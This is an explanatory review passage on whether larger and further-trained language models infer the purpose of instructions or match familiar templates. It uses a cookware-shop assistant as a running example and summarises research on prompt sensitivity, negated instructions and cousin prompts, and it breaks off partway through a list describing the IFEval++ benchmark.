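# Do Larger and Further-Trained Language Models Infer the Purpose of Instructions, or Match Familiar Patterns?

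## What template matching and purpose inference each predict

Current language models follow instructions far more reliably than the models of 2021 did, but it is less clear what changed. One explanation is template matching, in which a model responds to an instruction based on its resemblance to instructions from its training, without using the instruction's purpose. The other is purpose inference, in which the model acts on what the person who wrote the instruction wants to achieve, including in cases the wording does not cover. Both terms describe behaviour and do not imply consciousness or inner experience.

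Suppose an online cookware shop uses a language model as its customer assistant. The shop is the operator, the business that deploys the model and sets its standing instructions. It writes these in a system prompt, which the model reads before the customer's first message. One instruction is "Do not discuss competitors' products". The owner wrote it so that the assistant would not send customers to rivals, but she left out the reason, as people usually do.

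Two customers write to the shop. A man owns a rival brand's pan and asks whether the shop's 28 cm lid will fit it. The wording of the owner's instruction covers his question, since answering it requires discussing a competitor's product. Her reason for the instruction doesn't apply, because she will sell a lid if it fits. A woman looking at one of the shop's own steel pans asks who sells the same pan for less. She names no competitor and the shop stocks the pan, but this is exactly the conversation that worried the owner.

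A template matcher would refuse the man, probably by politely saying it can't comment on other brands. It would have no ready refusal for the woman, so it would match her question to the most familiar pattern it fits, a helpful shopping answer that names a few retailers. A purpose inferrer would ask the man for his pan's inner diameter and tell him whether the lid fits. It would tell the woman that it can't help with other shops' prices, and perhaps mention a sale.

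All of this assumes that the model has identified the right purpose. If a lawyer had written the line for fear of making claims about other firms' goods, the lid answer would be risky and the refusal correct.

Suppose the shop tests its assistant with only the woman's question, and the assistant correctly declines to name other sellers. This is weak evidence that the model worked out what the line is for. It may instead have learned from customer-service transcripts that talk of cheaper sellers usually meets a refusal, or it may refuse whenever a restriction is even loosely related to the topic. A correct answer to the lid question is also weak evidence, because a model that ignored the system prompt would get it right too.

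Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, make this point with a question that went round social media in February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. "Drive" is correct because the car has to be there, but a model that always favours driving also answers "drive". They therefore also ask a companion question without that condition, in which the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, and score how much the answer changes between the two. The cookware customers work in a similar way, since a model that refuses everything gets the man's case wrong and a model that answers everything gets the woman's wrong.

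### Training stages and scale

The model receives the shop's instruction as text, after other people have finished training the model in stages. How it responds to the instruction depends on that training.

Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers, often billions, that determine its output) to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues text plausibly, but it continues an instruction like any other text, so it may follow "Summarise this letter" with three more exercises, as if the instruction were part of a worksheet.

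Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example instructions paired with good responses. These examples are the most obvious source of templates. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes models that, after fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, responded appropriately to instructions for a task outside the mixture. It is hard to tell how different such a task is from those in the mixture, since a new task can look a good deal like an old one.

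The next stage is preference optimisation, in which people or automated graders compare responses and training makes the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to predict the human judgements, then train the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Either way, the result depends heavily on the judges, so if they prefer the cautious refusal in the lid conversation, the model learns to refuse.

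Developers also use reinforcement learning with more mechanical checks. The model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome (for example, by checking whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct), and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This is a common way to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning therefore depends partly on training and partly on what the model does when it is used, and many models can do more or less of it on request. Post-training covers everything after pre-training, and its stages overlap and repeat in practice.

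"Larger" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used in training. These usually rise together, but Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the earlier model Gopher, though it took a similar amount of computation to train. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than thirty models of various sizes on various amounts of the same text. A model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, predicted its scores on twelve test sets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

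Comparing a current model with one from 2022 cannot separate the effects of size and post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to separate them by estimating the highest score a model can reach with a given amount of pre-training computation, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the limits fitted to earlier models held up well for later releases. In mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, so later models could score higher with the same amount of computation. Post-training is the obvious possible explanation for that gain, though better training data could also produce it.

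### What behaviour should stay the same, and what should change

Any model has to be tested on two requirements. First, its behaviour should stay the same when only the wording changes. If the owner rewrites her line as "Avoid talking about other brands' goods", both customers should get the same answers as before. Second, its behaviour should change when something relevant to the purpose changes, even if the line doesn't. Suppose the shop starts matching any lower price a customer finds, and adds a sentence about this to the system prompt. The shop can now keep the woman's business by talking about a rival's price, so a purpose inferrer would tell her about the offer and ask where she saw the pan for less.

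A test of purpose inference needs to check both that a model's answers stay the same under rewording and that they change when the meaning does. A model that ignores system prompts would pass the first check, and so would fail only if the second were included, while a model whose answers change with every comma would pass the second alone. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) includes both in one experiment. It took 50 programming exercises and, in separate runs, deleted words from the description or swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". The models' programs were then run against the tests for the original exercise, so a program that still passed after a swap was usually a solution to the original exercise rather than the edited one. The deletions are harder to interpret than the swaps, because a careful programmer would ask for the missing text if most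 of the description were gone.

Webson and Pavlick (2021) applied this logic to earlier models in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* A human annotator who understands a clear instruction for a fairly easy task should do better with it than with a misleading instruction, an irrelevant one or none at all. If a model does equally well in all these conditions, the meaning of the instruction has little effect on its performance. Webson and Pavlick call differences between the conditions "necessary—but not sufficient" for language understanding. They also caution that someone can understand an instruction and still do badly because the task is too hard or because she decides to ignore what she was told. A model that gives the man a wrong answer about the lid may lack the pan's measurements.

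Most experiments of this kind do not use a setting like a shop. Webson and Pavlick asked models whether one sentence follows from another. Ismailov and Asanova used programming exercises, and Li and colleagues left the system prompt empty on their main benchmark. The practical case is an operator whose instructions did not foresee a situation, and the evidence about it is mostly indirect.

### Broader coverage or a qualitative shift

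If the newest models do well on both requirements, the cause could be broader coverage or a qualitative shift. Broader coverage means that a model has learned more patterns, which is a real improvement and may be all that a shop with ordinary instructions needs. A qualitative shift means that the model handles instructions differently, so its success no longer depends on how closely they resemble training examples.

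Template matching and purpose inference make the same prediction for familiar instructions but different predictions for strange ones. If newer models have improved by matching a broader range of patterns, their success rate will still fall as instructions get stranger, as it does for older models, but the fall will begin at stranger instructions. If they have shifted to inferring purpose, their success rate will stay roughly flat. They will still fail sometimes, but their failures will be associated with the difficulty of the task (long sums, missing facts) rather than the oddness of the instruction.

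The ban on competitors' products is a poor test because training data presumably contain many such bans. A better test would be a line such as "Do not mention the copper range before noon", with a separate paragraph about deliveries in the system prompt that says the supplier confirms the day's copper stock at noon. At eleven o'clock, a customer asks how to return a copper saucepan. A model that relies only on broad coverage has few patterns for noon rules, so it may well refuse, or answer one customer and refuse the next. A model that acts on the purpose treats this like the lid question and explains the returns policy.

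However, it is hard to measure how strange an instruction is to a model. Developers publish little about their training data, so outside researchers have to guess which instructions are unfamiliar, and a test that was novel in 2023 may be in the training data of a 2026 model. If performance stays flat as instructions get stranger, the reason can therefore be that the training data now covers even the strangest instructions in the test. A decline in performance is easier to interpret, provided that the strange instructions are not also harder.

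A model might also do both. It might infer purposes in customer service, where it had a lot of practice in training, and match patterns in less familiar settings. Both might shape a single answer, with the purpose favoring one response and habit another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that some abilities credited to large models break down into memory, linguistic knowledge and working out the task from examples in the prompt. There's no reason why those parts should grow at the same rate. So it makes more sense to ask how much of a model's success remains as instructions become less familiar, and for which kinds of instruction, than to ask whether it infers purposes or matches patterns.

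### Why a sudden jump in a score need not be a shift

It is tempting to look for a qualitative shift in a graph of scores, at the point where the line shoots up. Suppose the shop owner counts a day as clean if the assistant gets through ten tricky conversations without a mistake. A model that handles each conversation correctly with probability 0.90 has a clean day with probability

0.90^10 ≈ 0.35.

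If success per conversation rises to 0.98, the figure becomes

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82.

To an owner who counts clean days, the assistant has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding, while its success rate per conversation rose by eight points. Including earlier, weaker models makes the improvement look more sudden, because success rates of 0.70 and 0.80 give clean days only 3% and 11% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent. If mistakes cluster on the same days, clean days are more common and the jump is smaller.

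The same arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute over "emergent abilities", which Wei and colleagues defined in 2022 as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Their examples included three-digit arithmetic and instruction following. In one family of models, fine-tuning on instructions made the smaller models worse and helped only at a much larger size, although another group soon got instruction following from smaller models of a different design. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps came from the scoring. If an answer of several digits scores only when every digit is right, steady progress per digit looks like a sudden jump. When they counted wrong digits in the same GPT-3 outputs, the improvement was smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities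 claimed on one large benchmark appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, answered that people often care about the exact result, and that on some tasks a kink remained even under a smooth measure. Du and colleagues later found four test sets on which models stayed at chance until pre-training loss fell below about 2.2. On two of these, they also measured the probability of the correct option instead of counting right answers, and the threshold remained. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs at each of several small model sizes, varying only the random starting values between runs. Single skills, such as repeating a sequence, appeared abruptly, at different moments in different runs, and earlier on average in the larger models.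 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

The outcome of this dispute would not settle whether models infer purpose. The ability to repeat a sequence, a very simple pattern, can appear all at once, so an abrupt gain may be a gain in template matching. A gradual curve doesn't rule out a shift either, because a benchmark that averages over hundreds of skills will rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly at a different time.

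## Prompt sensitivity across model size and fine-tuning

Staying the same under rewording is the easier of the two requirements to test. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results vary when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. Researchers have measured it in models of many sizes, before and after fine-tuning, so it is a good place to start looking for changes with size and fine-tuning.

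### How researchers measure it

The usual method is to write several paraphrases of one instruction, run the model on the same test items under each, and take the standard deviation of the scores, which shows how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose the owner of the cookware shop wants her assistant to label customer messages as complaints or not. She writes the instruction five ways and tries each on the same 100 old messages, with two models. These scores are invented:

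| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 62 | 75 | 70 | 81 | 62 | 70 | 8.3 |
| Larger model | 84 | 86 | 85 | 87 | 83 | 85 | 1.6 |

The smaller model's scores differ from its average by −8, 5, 0, 11 and −8. Their squares add up to 274. Dividing by four (one less than the number of versions) gives 68.5, whose square root is about 8.3. If the owner had written only one version, she would have thought the models were six points apart with version 4, or 22 points apart with version 1.

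Some researchers report the gap between the best and worst phrasing instead, which is 19 points for the smaller model here and 4 for the larger. The gap is easier to picture, but it tends to grow as researchers try more phrasings, so gaps from different studies are hard to compare.

Both figures can miss changes in individual answers. If a model labels 80 of 100 messages correctly under each of two phrasings but makes its 20 mistakes on different messages each time, the standard deviation is zero even though 40 labels have changed. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) looked for this in four models on 11 tasks, with five to fifteen human-written phrasings per task. On average, a fixed ranking of the phrasings from best to worst left 54% of the variation on individual questions unexplained. A phrasing that helped with one question often hurt with another.

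The paraphrases also have to give enough information to work out the expected answer. Sadrieh discarded the phrasing "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The expected answer was "other location", which nobody could guess without seeing the list of categories. If the phrasing had stayed in, every model's low score on it would have counted as prompt sensitivity.

Early studies found that models were highly sensitive to how prompts were written. According to Sadrieh's review, Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only formatting, such as separators, letter case and spacing, and found differences of up to 76 accuracy points between formats that meant the same thing, though typical differences were smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrases on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that the wording could change how the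 models ranked. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

### Size and further training in the same models

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tested three sizes of one model family, Qwen3, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which kept other differences between the models small. The models judged whether a passage answers a search query. GPT-5.5 drafted ten paraphrases of the instruction, and Choi checked by hand that all ten called for the same judgement. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's judgements rank the top ten passages.

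The smallest model's scores varied widely with the wording of the prompt. The 1.7B model scored 0.20 with a short paraphrase that gives the question "Does the passage answer the query?" and the two allowed labels, and 0.42 with one that describes the same task in six sentences. The 8B model scored 0.70 and 0.72 with the same two paraphrases. Across all ten paraphrases, the standard deviation fell from 0.0905 at 1.7B to 0.0332 at 4B and 0.0126 at 8B, or from about 24% of the average score to 5% and then 2%.

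Part of this could be that larger models are better at the task. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Qwen-plus, eleven versions of each of 12,000 instructions and had another model grade the responses out of 100. Instructions with higher average scores varied much less between versions, and a linear fit between the two accounted for 70% of the variance. Some versions added typos, vague wording or irrelevant background, so they didn't all preserve the meaning exactly. The pattern is also expected arithmetically, since scores that average 95 out of 100 have little room to vary. That limit can't easily explain Choi's result, though, because the 8B model averaged 0.71, which left its scores room to move in both directions.

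Choi then trained each model with SFT on 10,000 query-passage pairs, keeping the instruction fixed within each run. Some runs used a short instruction and others a detailed one that defined relevance strictly. Choi did three runs of each kind and tested the models on the same ten paraphrases, none of which appeared in training. The table gives the standard deviations that Choi reports for the Qwen3 models and two models from other families.

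| Model | Before SFT | After SFT with the short instruction | After SFT with the detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

At the two smaller Qwen3 sizes, SFT cut sensitivity by 54% to 71%, whichever training instruction Choi used. At 8B, sensitivity fell by 31% after training with the short instruction and rose by 50% after training with the detailed one, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two changes was reliable, and a third training instruction, also more explicit than the short one, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. Gemma-2-9B showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not reliable, and Mistral-7B showed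 no such pattern. The average ranking score rose in every Qwen3 run, so a model can get better at a task without becoming less prompt-sensitive.

The drop at the smaller sizes could come from the models learning what the instruction means, but after 10,000 examples of one task, a small model may also handle a query and a passage the same way whatever the instruction says. A model that ignored the instruction completely would have a standard deviation of zero. Choi does not identify the mechanism, but mentions specialisation to the task as one possibility. Choi's paraphrases all ask for the same thing, so they can't separate the two explanations. One test would be to give the tuned model an instruction that asks for something else, such as marking the passages that fail to answer the query, and see whether it complies.

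Choi's experiment also doesn't test what happens when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Its "before" models were released versions that had already gone through instruction tuning, so the results show only the effect of extra training on a narrow task.

### Effects of few words and effects of many

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other questions, how prompt sensitivity varies with model size and fine-tuning across 50 open models. To find out what changes inside a model's answer when the prompt changes, the researchers broke each answer down into the contributions of particular combinations of words, which they call interactions.

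To find these contributions, they hide some of the words in a question behind a mask and record how strongly the model favours the right answer, and they repeat this for every combination of hidden words. One of their examples is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the model's score for the meaning "beginner" is 0 when both words are hidden, 0.1 when it sees only "green", 0.2 when it sees only "hand", and 2.0 when it sees both. The effect of the pair is what remains after subtracting what each word does alone:

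2.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0 = 1.7.

Almost all of the score comes from the two words together, as it should with an idiom. For a larger set of words S, the effect is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) · v(S′),

where the sum runs over every subset S′ of S, the bars count words, and v(S′) is the model's score when only the words in S′ are visible. Adding up all the effects, plus the score with everything hidden, gives back the model's original score exactly. Most effects turn out to be tiny, so Qin and colleagues keep only the strong ones.

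One experiment changed a detail of the prompt that shouldn't matter and measured which effects changed. In one case, the question asked which of four animals does NOT lay eggs, and the experiment changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding layout. The model switched from the right answer, dogs, to a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model still connected laying with eggs, but it lost the combination of words that answers the question.

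Qin and colleagues score each model by dividing the change in each strong effect by the effect's average size under the two prompts, then averaging the results. A score of 0 would mean that no strong effect changed, and the maximum of 2 would mean that every one vanished or changed sign. Scores for the 50 models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is a large change, about what a single effect would score if it shrank to less than a quarter of its size.

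Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Instruct and chat models were almost always steadier than the base models they came from.
- Larger models were steadier than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every input, were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of them. This held even when the number of parameters in use was similar.
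- Models were steadier when the prompt included worked examples, and most of the gain usually came from the first example.

Qin and colleagues attribute the first factor to SFT, but released chat models have often also gone through preference optimisation, so the comparison can't show which stage of post-training helped.

All four factors stabilized the effects that involve up to a third of the words in the input. Effects that involve more than two thirds of the words were the least stable to begin with, and the factors did much less for them. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern on open-ended questions, and when they paraphrased and reordered instructions instead of changing the format.

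Qin and colleagues also found that most strong effects were unstable under formatting changes even when the answer stayed the same. In the individual cases they plotted, the unstable share was 60% to 80%. When the answer did change, about half of the strong effects reversed direction and only 3% to 7% stayed roughly the same.

This fits poorly with the idea that larger models have moved to inferring purpose, because purpose usually depends on many words together. To handle the question about the copper saucepan before noon, a model has to combine the noon rule, the paragraph about deliveries and the customer's wish to return something. If size and fine-tuning mostly steady the contributions of short combinations, that looks more like better handling of familiar phrases. But the measure may exaggerate the problem. The effect of a six-word combination is a sum of 64 scores with alternating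 signs, so small fluctuations in each score can add up to a large one in the total. The scores also come from heavily masked sentences, which are unlike anything a customer would send. And a model can keep giving the right answer even when the contributions behind it shift.

### Evidence that size and tuning do not help

Cao and colleagues (2024), whose results Sadrieh summarises, found that size did not reduce prompt sensitivity in the 2023 Llama-2-chat models. The standard deviation across prompts rose slightly from the 7B model to the 70B model, from 0.133 to 0.156, although the average score also rose. For the 70B model, the largest in the family, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 45 points. The worst prompt scored only 9.38%, so a test using that prompt alone would have suggested that the model could hardly do the task.

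Sadrieh's own experiments with newer models fall in between. On unseen tasks, the small models (Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B) varied several times as much on individual questions as the two 8B models. The gap between the best and worst phrasing also narrowed with size in the Llama family, but it widened in the Qwen family. Sadrieh suspects it widened because the larger Qwen model's output layer was left out of the training. The gap still ranged from 34% of the average score for Llama3.1-8B to 57% for Llama3.2-1B.

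Fine-tuning can also make a model more sensitive to changes in a prompt that keep its intent. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) tuned five base models of 1B to 8B parameters on three instruction datasets. The usual method trains the model only to predict the response and gives no weight to predicting the instruction. Chatterjee and colleagues varied both weights across 525 training runs and measured sensitivity to rewordings, spelling errors and format changes. The usual method gave the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The tuned model was often more sensitive than its base model, and for Llama-3-8B this happened with all three datasets.

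They suspect that full weight on the responses encourages a model to memorise patterns in them. In their measurements, the usual method left the probability of the responses largely unchanged in most models but made the instructions less probable, which they think could harm a model's grasp of instructions. Lowering the weight on the responses consistently reduced prompt sensitivity. If they are right, ordinary instruction tuning can push a model towards template matching, at least in smaller models and with short training runs.

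These results seem to contradict Qin and colleagues, who found instruct models steadier than base models almost everywhere, but the two studies used different models and measures. Qin and colleagues tested finished models from companies and research institutes, while Chatterjee and colleagues tuned models themselves for one to five passes over a single dataset. It seems likely that SFT can raise or lower sensitivity, depending on the data and how the developers weight it, and that the developers of released models have mostly lowered it.

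### Disputes about scoring

Some of the variation may come from the way researchers score answers. Choi, Hua and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can appear sensitive to prompts partly because of how it is evaluated, even when its underlying decision is stable. They tested this on a product-search task with Qwen3-8B by scoring the same judgements in two ways. Under free generation, the model writes its answer and a program reads the label from the start of the text. Under forced choice, the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the two labels and takes the label with the higher one.

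Average accuracy was almost the same under both scoring methods, at about 66% before SFT and 67% after, but sensitivity differed. Under free generation, the standard deviation rose after SFT from 0.0121 to 0.0141 with one training instruction and to 0.0171 with another. Under forced choice, it fell from 0.0136 to 0.0119 with the first instruction and rose slightly to 0.0138 with the second. The model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so badly formatted answers can't account for the difference. None of the changes is more than half a percentage point, but with the first instruction, whether sensitivity rose or fell depended on the scoring method. Choi's passage-ranking results all come from comparing label probabilities, so they are consistent with one another but don't show what the models would have written.

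Forced choice can also make a model look steadier than it is. When Sadrieh scored models by which of the given options they rated most likely, the gap between the best and worst phrasings shrank for every model, and most training methods became indistinguishable with Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh prefers to score written answers because a deployed assistant has to write its reply without a list of candidates. That is the right choice for the shop owner, whose customers only see what the assistant writes. Forced choice is useful for testing whether a model has worked out what an instruction asks for, because it removes some accidents of wording from the answer.

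### Frontier models

Almost all of this evidence comes from open models, often with 8 billion parameters or fewer. No published test seems to have given the strongest models of 2026 a set of true paraphrases and reported how much the results varied. The closest is *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which gave eight models 1,037 questions from the admission test for American law schools, with no extra prompt, with a prompt that cast the model as an expert, and with a prompt that required a structured format.

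GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 stayed within two percentage points in every pairwise comparison, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did so in eight out of nine. These frontier models, all from 2025, scored 97% to 99% with every prompt, which left hardly any room for a prompt to make a difference. The smaller models showed no significant differences either, but their results were too variable to establish that the prompts were equivalent. The prompts varied the role and format but not the question, and an LSAT question is much more explicit than a typical line in a system prompt.

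GPT-5.4, a newer model, did much worse on a different test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that on one legal classification task, where about half of the correct answers were "yes", the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time when the prompt contained worked examples and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt. On five tasks with worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was between 36% and 67%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored over 87% on all five. The paper treats this as a problem with that prompt format rather than a limit on what GPT-5.4 can do, and the model's recovery under the simpler prompt supports that. The two prompts differ by more than a paraphrase, so this isn't a clean measurement of sensitivity. Still, GPT-5.4 failed with the prompt that contained worked examples, which had steadied the open models in Qin and colleagues' tests.

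*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that prompt sensitivity persists in a different form. GPT-3's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the order of its examples. Later models are less sensitive to these choices, but according to the review they can still respond to changes in the requested output format, how the conversation is divided into turns, or which tools are available. An operator changes these things when she moves her assistant from website chat to email.

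### What steadiness under paraphrase can show

High sensitivity to paraphrasing is evidence against purpose inference only if the paraphrases have the same meaning, and some differ slightly ("avoid" is a little softer than "do not"). Low sensitivity is much weaker evidence for purpose inference, because a model can become less sensitive just from exposure to more phrasings.

Sadrieh trained two small models on increasing numbers of phrasings per task, from one up to an average of about six. With more phrasings, the models' answers varied less and their scores on the worst phrasing rose, though each added phrasing helped less than the one before. Models trained on many phrasings outperformed models trained on one by more when the test reused tasks and phrasings from training than when it used new tasks. Sadrieh concludes that the advantage came largely from what the training data covered.

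A more direct method of teaching consistency, penalising a model when it answered two phrasings of the same question differently, had the same limit. In the Llama models, it made the outputs agree on the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. Sadrieh also trained two small models to represent paraphrases similarly inside the network, because Aissi and colleagues (2025) had found that models group prompts by shared words more than by shared meaning. The representations became more similar, but accuracy and consistency did not improve.

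These models had at most 8B parameters and were tested mostly on short-answer tasks, so larger models may become less sensitive to prompt wording in another way. Exposure to more paraphrases is a less obvious explanation for the effect of size if the models in a family train on much the same text, because the larger model then sees no more paraphrases than the smaller one. But it may retain more of them, which would still give it broader coverage.

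An assistant that wrongly refuses the lid question under every wording of the shop owner's instruction also looks consistent. To catch this error, she would have to change the instruction's meaning as well as its wording.

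## Small edits that change what an instruction means

Suppose the shop owner changes "Do not discuss competitors' products" to "Do not discuss competitors' prices". The lid question is now clearly allowed, so an assistant that still refuses to answer it is not using the word she changed. Researchers have tested models with such edits since 2021, mostly by rewriting the instructions for standard language tests, and the early models did badly.

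### Misleading and negated instructions

Webson and Pavlick tested models on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. For example, a sentence stating that weapons of mass destruction have been found in Iraq does not follow from one stating that none have been found yet. They wrote more than 30 templates, in five categories, for the words that accompany the two sentences.

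| Category | Example of the accompanying words |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." |
| Null | (nothing) |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They included T5 and T0, a version of T5 fine-tuned on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, none of them for inference tasks. In most tests, the models first received between 4 and 256 correctly labelled sentence pairs.

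The irrelevant sentences worked as well as the clear instructions for every model and dataset. GPT-3 did about equally well with every category except the null one, so size alone did not help. Because a human annotator should do better with a clear instruction, Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models were not using instructions as people do. Most models did much worse with no words at all, so the objection they considered, that models simply ignore the accompanying words, can't fully explain the results.

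However, the labelled examples make the comparison with people less fair, because an annotator who has seen 32 correctly labelled pairs knows the task and could also ignore a sentence about fish stock. The tests without examples are more informative, and in those only the T0 models scored much above chance. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did as well with misleading questions as with clear ones. T0++, which has 11 billion parameters and was trained on more datasets, was the only model in the study that did significantly better with clear instructions than with every other category of instruction.

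Even T0++ scored 78% when the question was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same score it got with one of the clear instructions. All the sentences in that dataset are grammatical, so a model that answered the question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. Fine-tuning on instructions had mixed effects. When the models saw labelled examples, T0 distinguished less between clear and misleading instructions than the T5 of the same size.

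The answer words mattered more than the instructions. With 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant that. T0 often learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a clear question with the answers "cat" and "dog". A person can quickly learn to reply "cat" when the second sentence follows, but a model that matches familiar patterns would do better with the familiar answers.

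*Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) used a stronger edit that reversed the instruction. It tested models on 300 items from each of nine datasets, giving each item once with the original instruction and once with the reversed one. In one dataset, the original instruction asked for "the appropriate ending" to a sentence, and the edited version asked for "an inappropriate ending". Each answer is right under exactly one version, so a model that overlooks the edit and gives the same answers will always average 50% across the two. If it scores 80% on the original, for example, it scores 20% on the reversed version.

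Among four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the larger models did better on the original instructions and worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50% at every size. OPT models showed the same trend. InstructGPT and T0, which had been trained to follow instructions, did slightly better but also got worse with size. Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned small models on negated instructions. The models learned to give wrong answers but not to tell which instructions called for them, so their scores on the original instructions fell by about as much as their scores on the negated ones rose.

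The researchers also gave 100 items from each of three datasets to three 13-year-olds, and the best method trailed them by an average of 31.3 points. Three children are a small sample, but the gap is wide. Jang and colleagues suspect that requests for wrong answers are rare in pre-training text and that larger models favour the usual continuation more strongly, though they did not test this. If they are right, scale made these models worse at noticing the edit because it made them better at matching patterns. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the trend is weak evidence of how current models treat the word "incorrect".

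### Words that change the answer without changing the request

A model can also react to words that don't change the request. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, studied three models fine-tuned on FLAN, a widely used set of instruction templates. They argue that the negation results are ambiguous because FLAN's templates contain only positive instructions. A model could fail on negated instructions because it can't handle negation, or because its training included almost none.

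They therefore added a phrase that asks for nothing new, as in "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". Nobody wants unrelated text, so the phrase should not affect the answer. They made 80 versions of the phrase by combining ten adjectives that mean roughly "unrelated", such as "irrelevant", with eight nouns that are prominent in the FLAN templates, such as "summaries" and "questions".

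On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the prominent nouns lowered the average score from 47.1% to 45.8% for the 3B model, from 52.5% to 45.8% for the 11B model, and from 53.1% to 33.3% for the 20B model. The noun "answers" lowered the 20B model's score by only 1.2 points, but "questions" lowered it by 35.1 points, to 18%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was probably often writing something that wasn't one of the options. Perhaps it responded to a prompt containing "generating" and "questions" as a request to write questions.

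The 20B model was built on a different base model from the other two, so its larger drop may not be due to size. But the 3B and 11B models belong to the same family, and the 11B model dropped more. Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting, in which the models learned the templates too closely. This is the clearest evidence of template matching in these early models, because they responded to words according to the tasks those words usually accompany.

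### Cousin prompts

Newer models rarely fail in such obvious ways. IFEval is a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 kinds of requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. GPT-5 meets every requirement in 95.9% of the prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that pass these prompts also pass close variants, called cousin prompts.

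The study began with a pilot on 48 prompts that set a word count. The researchers varied the number in steps of ten, from 50 to 800, and asked for "at least", "at most" or "around" that many words. With Qwen3-8B, a change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail. A model near the limit of its ability will fail some prompts more or less at random, and any edit may change which ones. The failures may therefore be a less serious weakness than they seem, even though a person who can write to one limit can write to the other.

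To build the full IFEval++ benchmark, Dong and colleagues had a language model write three kinds of "cousin" prompts. One IFEval prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

- **Rephrasing** keeps the request and changes the wording, so it tests only whether a model copes with a paraphrase.
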